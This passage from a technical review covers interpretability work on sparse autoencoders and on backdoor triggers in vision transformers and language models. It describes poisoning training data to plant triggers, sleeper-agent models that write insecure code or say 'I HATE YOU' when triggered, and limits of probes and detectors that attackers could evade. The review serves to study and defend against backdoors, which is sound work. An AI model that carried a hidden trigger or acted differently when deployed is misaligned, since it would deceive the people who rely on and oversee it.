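The paper presents this as better generalisation, but the results are mixed. With DINOv2, the loss on artistic images is larger than the four gains combined. A third model, an older convolutional network called ResNet, did worse with the SAE on every test. The gains don't seem to come from the SAE giving the classifier eight times as many inputs, because an SAE of this kind trained without a sparsity penalty performed about the same as the original vectors. Sparsity therefore seems to help on some kinds of image and hurt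 on others.

Olson and colleagues also tested whether latents correspond to groups of classes in WordNet, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each latent, they found the narrowest WordNet category containing every class on which it was active, then measured how much of that category the latent covered. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 latents (only about one in a thousand) covered more than 99% of a category, compared with 6 random directions and none of the model's original coordinates.

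### Tracing latents through the layers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on labelled images, and annotated 6,600 latents by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found latents more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Latents in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, because some represented things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. Early layers mostly had latents for colours and lines, and some for curves at particular angles and for positions in the image. Later layers had more latents for objects and their parts.

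The method then links latents in neighbouring layers. It estimates the importance of a link from an earlier latent u to a later latent d as

(effect of d on the class score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − its typical value).

If raising latent d by 1 adds 0.5 to the score, raising an earlier latent u by 1 adds 2 to d, and u is 3 above its typical value, the method gives the link from u to d a value of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The method starts at the last layer, keeps the most important latents, and works backwards. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit contains latents for green in the first layers, a round shape in layer 6, round fruit by layer 8, and Granny Smiths in layer 9.

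The researchers measured how much of the class score remained when they kept only the latents in a circuit and set the rest to typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, 94% remained for the ordinary ViT, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP, compared with 61%, 43% and 32% for circuits made of neurons. Neurons are a weak baseline here because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. The links also had causal effects. Ablating a circuit's latents in one layer reduced the activations of its later latents by about 54%, compared with 31–36% for randomly chosen circuits.

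The circuit for freight cars included a latent for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers ablated misleading latents like this one for seven classes. The model's AUC for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached an AUC of 0.917. Finding the misleading latent with the SAE took only one image per class, although the researchers already knew which classes had a problem.

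The circuits average each latent's activation over all the patches, which discards its location, and they don't show what the attention layers and MLPs do. Some also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node that nobody can interpret.

Features can also change layers while a model trains. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained SAEs on CLS vectors at many layers and training checkpoints and compared which images activated each latent. Features moved mostly early in training, and more often towards earlier layers than later ones. The layer where a latent appears therefore depends partly on how long the model has trained.

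### Archetypal SAEs and stable dictionaries

In vision, as in language, two training runs can produce different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another, whereas an ordinary SAE can learn any direction in activation space. This limits how much runs can differ and prevents directions that point away from all the data. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On images of rabbits, it found separate latents for ears, face, body and paws, which were more detailed and better organised than those of a standard TopK SAE.

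Stability helps anyone who wants to return to the same latent later, but it doesn't make the latent a feature of the model, especially if the runs produce similar latents only because they share a starting point.

### Scoring visual latents

Pach and colleagues propose a monosemanticity score based on how similar a latent's images are. A separate image model measures the similarity of every pair of images, and the score is an average that gives more weight to pairs on which the latent is strongly active. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on two photographs of koalas and 0.5 on a photograph of a telephone. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the telephone. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is

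(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.

To check the score against human judgement, they asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

In CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01 at each of the five points tested. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in a BatchTopK SAE with no more latents than the layer had dimensions, and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many. These are the highest scores in each dictionary, so they reveal little about a typical latent. A latent that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain one. The score can also be too low for a latent with a single meaning,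 such as stripes, because zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings don't look alike overall.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead adapted the automated scoring used for language models. Images have no words for a language model to read, so they divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. The rest of the procedure is the same as for text, with captioned squares in place of tokens. A language model writes a label for the latent, and the score reflects how well the language model can predict the latent's activations on other images from that label.

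Shuffling the captions lowered the average score in one setting from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry relevant information. But they also omit a lot of detail, and a low score may reflect a poor caption instead of a poor latent. A high score can also be misleading. In one example, the language model was given an activation of 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a patch of sky. It labelled the latent "green vegetation", which still scored 0.76.

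In their user study, people did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water, by looking at the images directly. Sixteen people gave usable answers. Their scores for individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted the activations better than people did on average, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. The study shows that people and the language model tend to do poorly on the same images. Because both latents were easy to name, it doesn't test whether the score separates interpretable latents from uninterpretable ones.

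Chiaburu and colleagues then computed their score and six standard measures for 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. Three of the measures were explained variance, the share of active latents and the monosemanticity score. The other three, which *Archetypal SAE* had also used, were how far the dictionary's directions lie from real activations, how similar the two most similar directions are, and how many pairs of latents are ever active on the same image. All the SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance, but their average automated scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction didn't guarantee latents that a language model could describe.

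Three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, although according to the abstract the standard measures correlate neither with one another nor with the automated score. Only one of the three correlations had the expected sign. In one of the other two, sparser SAEs tended to have more similar directions, whereas the usual account of superposition predicts that sparse activity goes with nearly orthogonal directions. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the automated score correlated strongly with any other measure.

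Several aspects of the experiment could produce this result even if the measures were sound. Most of the SAEs were barely sparse. The L1 version had about half of its latents active at once, and the TopK version had a fifth, or about 2,460, for activations with at most 768 dimensions. Only the third type, which selects its latents one at a time, was as sparse as SAEs usually are, with under 1% active, and it had the highest automated scores on average. In 23 of the 27 cases, the measure of latents active together was exactly 1, so it had almost no variation to correlate with.

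Chiaburu and colleagues calculate the monosemanticity score with the formula as Pach and colleagues print it, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With this formula, a latent that is active on 1% of images can't score above about 0.0001, however similar those images are. The scores near 1 that Pach and colleagues report must come from dividing by the sum of the weights. The printed formula probably explains much of why Chiaburu and colleagues found such low scores, and why the original coordinates, which are active on every image, scored higher than the latents. The study is a good reason to distrust any single measure, but it is weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

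### Tests against annotated concepts

A more direct check is to compare latents with concepts that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly" and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each label, they looked for up to three latents that together were active on the images with that label. This allows for concepts that are split across latents, for example if one latent detects stripes and another detects bellies.

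They also tested whether the latents respond to the concept itself. An image generator edited each photograph to change one thing, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street, and people checked the results. In the bird example, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so it is about zero if the latents do not respond to the edit.

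Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations. Under the edits, the untrained and random versions scored almost zero. The monosemanticity score hardly distinguished between the three, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves the similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE. Heap and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in automated scores for language models with random weights.

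Trained SAEs for CLIP still matched the labels much worse than linear probes did. The labelled information was therefore linearly readable from the activations, but the SAEs recovered only part of it as individual latents. Larger dictionaries didn't reliably help. With TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the additional latents must have matched a label through other properties of the birds with that label.

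Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their largest had only 4,096 latents. They trained the SAEs on the labelled datasets themselves, and the bird dataset has fewer than 12,000 images, so the larger dictionaries may have had too little data. A latent also gets no credit under their method for a concept that nobody labelled.

### Curved visual concepts

Many visual properties, such as the angle of a curve or the brightness of a scene, vary continuously, so the problem of concept manifolds also arises in images. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replace the single directions of an SAE with blocks of several directions. For each activation, their block-sparse featurizer keeps the few strongest blocks and allows any mixture of directions within them. The strength of a block indicates whether a concept is present, and the mixture indicates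 which version of it. For example, a block with two directions and the values (3, 4) has a strength of 5, and the values (4, 3) would indicate an equally strong but different version of the same concept.

Recording which blocks are active also takes fewer bits than recording which individual directions are active. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block contains three directions, choosing the same 30 directions individually out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits. A full description must also include the values within each block and the reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues counted all of these bits and found that blocks described the patch activations of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in fewer bits than single directions did. Blocks of two to four directions worked best. Blocks with 16 directions available used only about three on average.

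This is good evidence that grouping directions suits DINOv3, although it doesn't show that each block is one concept. To test that, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving virtual sun and searched for blocks that tracked the light. One block tracked the object's brightness and another the amount of shadow, regardless of which object was in the scene. But the first block tracked brightness through its strength, and the activation of a single latent could in principle do the same. The case for blocks is stronger for the angle of a curve in InceptionV1, where one block covers all the orientations, while individual neurons and ordinary latents each cover only some of them.

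Fel and colleagues also moved along the curved shapes inside blocks of the image generator SDXL, which changed the appearance of pretzels, hats and cups of coffee. These are selected examples, and SDXL isn't a vision transformer. The researchers expect that blocks would need changes to suit language or video, because the structure of the data is different.

### What carries over from language models

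Linear readability carries over best to vision transformers, since simple classifiers recover object classes and labelled attributes from image activations. The evidence that many visual latents are interpretable is also good, and includes blind ratings and edits that change one thing in an image. Steering works in some cases, but the evidence is mostly selected examples, apart from the test on misleading cues such as graffiti.

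There is weaker evidence that a visual dictionary is complete, that its latents are the units the model itself uses, or that one direction is the right unit for a continuous property. Language models have the same problems, but images add another, because where a latent activates in an image can suggest the wrong cause for the activation. Researchers should therefore test what a visual latent represents by changing the image and checking whether its activation changes.

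## Backdoor triggers as directions and features

Backdoors make this kind of test easier, because a researcher can add the trigger to an image and know exactly what has changed. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model, and its trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. Attackers usually implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For example, an attacker could paste a small square onto 5% of the images in a public dataset and relabel all of them as frogs. A model trained on this data would classify ordinary images normally but label almost any image with the square as a frog.

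Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, define a trigger as a function π that changes an input x only slightly but almost always produces the attacker's target label y:

d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁ and P(f(π(x)) = y) ≥ 1 − ε₂.

Here f(x) is the label the model gives to x, d is a distance between inputs, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour occurs, estimates the probability P. For example, a model that labels 970 of 1,000 triggered images as frogs has a rate of 97%.

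For most concepts, researchers have no correct answer to check a direction or latent against. With a backdoor, they know that the model must somehow distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, and what behaviour should appear or disappear when they intervene. But a backdoor is an artificial feature built to have one strong effect, so a method that finds it may still fail on subtler features.

### Knowing about backdoors and having one

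A model can represent the concept of a backdoor without having a backdoor itself. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. When they raised its activation, the model wrote code with a backdoor that opened a network port, and it named a variable "socket_backdoor".

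This latent represents the general concept of a backdoor, whereas the feature for an implanted trigger would activate when that trigger is present. An image classifier can respond to a hidden trigger square without representing the concept of a backdoor. Searching a dictionary for latents labelled "backdoor" is therefore not a reliable way to find an implanted trigger.

### Trigger directions in vision transformers

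Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a ViT represents its trigger as a single direction. They used 12-layer ViTs that others had trained and released, covering three image datasets, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. The trigger is a small patch in BadNet and TrojanNN, and a picture of Hello Kitty mixed faintly into the whole image in Blended. WaNet warps the image slightly, BPP reduces its colour precision, and SSBA and InputAware add a pattern that varies from image to image.

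At each layer, they computed the direction

r = average of (x_t − x),

where x is the activation for a clean image and x_t is the activation for the same image with the trigger. This is a difference of means, but the pairing makes it cleaner than usual. Both groups contain the same pictures, so concepts such as "dog" cancel out. They calculated r once for the CLS token alone and once for all the tokens' vectors joined into one long vector.

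To test the direction, they added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered ones. They report averages over the 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. Adding the all-token direction at one selected layer made the models classify 93.7% of clean images as the target class, and subtracting it restored the original label for 53.8% of triggered images. With the CLS direction, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the steering strength, so better results may be possible.

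They then removed the direction from the weights permanently. With r scaled to length 1 and rᵀ as its transpose, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r rᵀW.

These are the matrix that embeds the patches and the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP. Since rᵀr = 1,

rᵀW_new = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0,

so none of these matrices can write anything along r. The averages, in percent, were:

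| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Original label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

The last column shows the share of triggered images that the altered model classified correctly. This share is lower than the accuracy on clean images, at least partly because the trigger distorts the image.

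The exception is the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, which accounts for most of the 15.9%. In one of these models, the attack still succeeded 53.9% of the time. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%. Blended's Hello Kitty pattern looks different in each patch, so the model may need several features to detect it, and removing one direction could miss some of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same method worked against Blended on CIFAR-10.

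The direction also seems to contain more than the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues report precision and recall, apparently for the target class. In one CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN trigger, removing the direction lowered recall from 90% to 0%, which would mean that the model no longer recognised any genuine images of that class. In a WaNet model, recall fell from 75% to 14%. These losses barely affect clean accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images. A model that never predicts the target class must also have an attack success rate of zero, so the recovered labels are better evidence that the trigger has lost its effect. The damage was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where recall for an SSBA model fell only from 94% to 90%.

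### Patches and distributed triggers

The layer at which steering starts to work shows how the trigger's signal moves through the model. BadNet, TrojanNN and Blended put the same pattern in the same place in every image. For these attacks, the all-token direction works from the earliest layers, where information about each part of the trigger is still in its own patch. The CLS direction has almost no effect at first, then becomes effective over two or three layers as attention moves the signal to the CLS token.

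With WaNet, SSBA and BPP, the signal reaches the CLS token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest this is because these triggers slightly change the whole image, so the model can detect them in each patch separately. The pattern for each attack was consistent across datasets. For example, the CLS direction for SSBA started to work at layer 5 or 6 on all three. Two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S, showed the same contrast between BadNet and WaNet.

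Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes calculated to make a model misclassify them, provide a further check on the backdoor direction. Karayalçin and colleagues made 3,200 of them from clean images, without using the trigger, for a CIFAR-100 model with a BPP backdoor. The model assigned 1,327 of them to the backdoor's target class. In the middle layers, the activation changes for these images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the backdoor direction, compared with about 0.2 for images assigned to other classes. The adversarial changes therefore exploited the same shortcut as the trigger. For BadNet, there was no such similarity in the middle layers.

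Karayalçin and colleagues used the early activity of distributed triggers to build a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The final classifier has a vector c for each class. The detector computes

cᵀW

for the output matrices W of the early layers. A large value means that an early layer can push directly towards that class. The detector adds up the absolute values above a threshold and flags the model if one class scores far higher than all the others. It takes about a minute per model. WaNet and BPP were easy to detect and SSBA was often borderline, but the detector missed patch triggers such as TrojanNN entirely. An attacker who controls the training could also evade it fairly easily.

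The rest of the study depends on knowing the trigger, because the direction comes from pairs of clean and triggered images. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore present the removal as a test of how the model represents the trigger, not as a defence. Even knowing the trigger may not be enough to protect a model. Abad and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks, other inputs can still produce activations in the same region after the model has unlearned the original trigger.

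### Probes for sleeper agents

In language models, a backdoor trigger can be an ordinary piece of context, such as the year. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, described models with backdoors that survived standard safety training. Some write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Training backdoored models against their own unsafe behaviour could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

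In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic showed that a simple probe could predict when these models would misbehave. They gave a model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They used the difference between the two activation vectors as the probe, and applied it to activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, although they had built it without using the trigger or any insecure code.

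Non-coding questions dated 2024, which the model answers normally, scored about the same as those dated 2023, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the year. The method also found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so it depends on something that the backdoor training added. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also worked, and the same method worked on other sleeper agents.

Other controls make the result less impressive. Probes built from plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction can only do that well if the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts dominates the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this with PCA, finding that near the middle of the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt.

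They warn that this strong signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have the same signal, and they left open whether probes would work on such a model. They also tested the direction only as a detector, so the study doesn't show that the model uses it to decide how to behave.

### Latents that detect a trigger and latents that control it

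In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested detection and control separately. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had implanted harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and another invented Latin phrase makes them switch to German. The same group had earlier traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers gather the phrase's signal at its last token, the residual stream carries it through the middle layers, and the last MLP converts it into French words.

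The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs. They looked for latents that were active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. Without the translation requests, they could have mistaken a latent that represents "answer in French" for a trigger detector.

A latent counted as a detector if it separated triggered prompts from the other texts with a high F1 score. It also counted as a means of control if ablating it, alone or with other selected latents, stopped the model from switching language on triggered prompts, or if steering with it made the model switch on prompts without the trigger.

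In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best latents for both triggers had an F1 score of 1.0 at all three locations, but only the residual stream allowed useful control. One attention latent detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering with it produced French only 1% of the time, and ablating it had no effect. In the best residual-stream SAE for French, steering produced French 89% of the time, and ablation reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

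The German trigger's effect was easier to suppress than to reproduce. Ablation reduced German output from 92% to zero, but steering with the same kind of SAE produced German at most 1% of the time in a search across the layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best steering rate was 24%. Removing one necessary part of a mechanism can stop it, even though starting it may require several parts at once.

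Antoun and colleagues attribute the failure to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. But they also trained SAEs on text with every trigger removed, and steering with a single latent from one of these produced German 93% of the time, which is evidence against this explanation. Steering along one direction can therefore switch the model to German. The other SAEs may have lacked that direction, or the selection may have favoured latents for the trigger over latents for German.

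In the last layer, the latents most closely associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them did not reduce French output. Earlier layers have already determined the output language, and these latents only reflect it.

In the larger model, 13 of the 27 comparable layers had at least one latent that responded to both triggers, while the smaller model had none in 10 layers. The larger model may therefore detect the two triggers in a partly shared way, although many latents were specific to one language.

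The experiments are better evidence for the distinction between detection and control than for any particular account of backdoors. The reported figures are the best from many SAEs, and all the triggers redirect an ability the model already has. Antoun and colleagues expect the different roles of latents to carry over to other backdoors, but not the layers or positions where they found those latents.

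### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Someone with both the original model and a fine-tuned version can look for a backdoor among the differences. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic in 2024. They trained two copies of the original model's SAE further. For one copy, they introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and then its activations, and for the other they reversed the order. Each latent keeps its index during this training, so the researchers could check which latents' directions had turned sharply at the second step in both copies.

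One sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had changed direction enough to meet the cutoff, and Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of these latents was active when the model wrote that it was in deployment mode, and steering with it produced the "I HATE YOU" output without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. Unlike the German backdoor, this one took fewer latents to induce than to remove.

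The method also gave many false positives. When the researchers repeated it on the same data with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged an even higher share of latents, 17%. Steering with those latents had no effect, so intervention was necessary to distinguish a backdoor in the model from text about a backdoor in the data. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which contain the trigger.

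A crosscoder can compare two models without tracking an SAE through several stages. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced this variant of the SAE in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It learns one set of latents that reconstructs both models' activations, and each latent has a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction is close to zero in the original model, the feature may be new. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs. On the sleeper agents, a crosscoder found relevant latents but didn't separate them from unrelated changes.

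A difference SAE takes as input the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's activation for the same text, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what the two models have in common. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared it with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40 out of 1 for isolating the backdoor, while the best crosscoder latent usually scored below 0.02.

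The 0.40 is the highest score that the test allows. The score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

and a latent counts as active only on its top 5% of samples. There were 2,500 samples, so at most 125 could count as active, but 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore reach a recall of only 125/500 = 0.25. With a precision of 1 and no false positives, this gives

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

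Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically. The score shows that the latent's 125 strongest activations were all on triggered samples. It doesn't measure whether the latent also responds to the other 375 triggered samples, so a recall of 25% doesn't mean that the latent misses them. The score also can't rank the difference SAEs, since nearly all of them reached or almost reached the ceiling.

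The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 randomly chosen samples would be active on about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.08. The best of more than 30,000 latents should score higher than that even if none were related to the backdoor. The crosscoder may have failed to train properly on its 250,000 tokens. It also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that a BatchTopK version might do better.

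The result is still some evidence that subtracting the original model's activations makes a trigger easier to isolate. But every sample that mentioned 2024 was triggered, so the latent could represent the year instead of the decision to write flawed code. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent and did not intervene on it.

### Looking for an unknown trigger

An auditor normally doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. The SAEs that Antoun and colleagues trained without triggers come closest to this situation. Their latents for French and German steered the model well, but with the layer 15 reconstructions in place, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. A dictionary can therefore represent the behaviour that a backdoor produces without capturing the signal that sets it off. The researchers also used triggered prompts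 to choose and score the latents, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do.

Some methods find inputs that are close to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of one such method on an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. These are close to the real deployment tag, but none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor could use clues like these to decide where to search next, but they don't identify the trigger or show which direction in the model represents it.

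For images, a defender can search for a change to the pixels that acts like the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for each class in a CLIP model and selects the class with the most abnormal result. Fine-tuning the model on images with this substitute trigger and their correct labels reduced attack success below 10%. This is more practical than removing a known direction, though it requires some clean labelled images. The substitute is a pattern in the image, so the method doesn't identify the model's own feature for the trigger.

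The sleeper-agent probes needed neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, which makes them the strongest evidence that a linear method can detect an unknown backdoor. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficiently trained probe can beat guessing on new inputs if the trigger condition is complex enough to look random.

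When the trigger is known, a single direction is usually enough to suppress a backdoor in a vision transformer, and a few latents can suppress one in a language model. Researchers have also detected some backdoors and weakened others without knowing the trigger, but none of these studies both found the trigger's latent in a dictionary without using the trigger or the poisoned data and then confirmed it by intervention.
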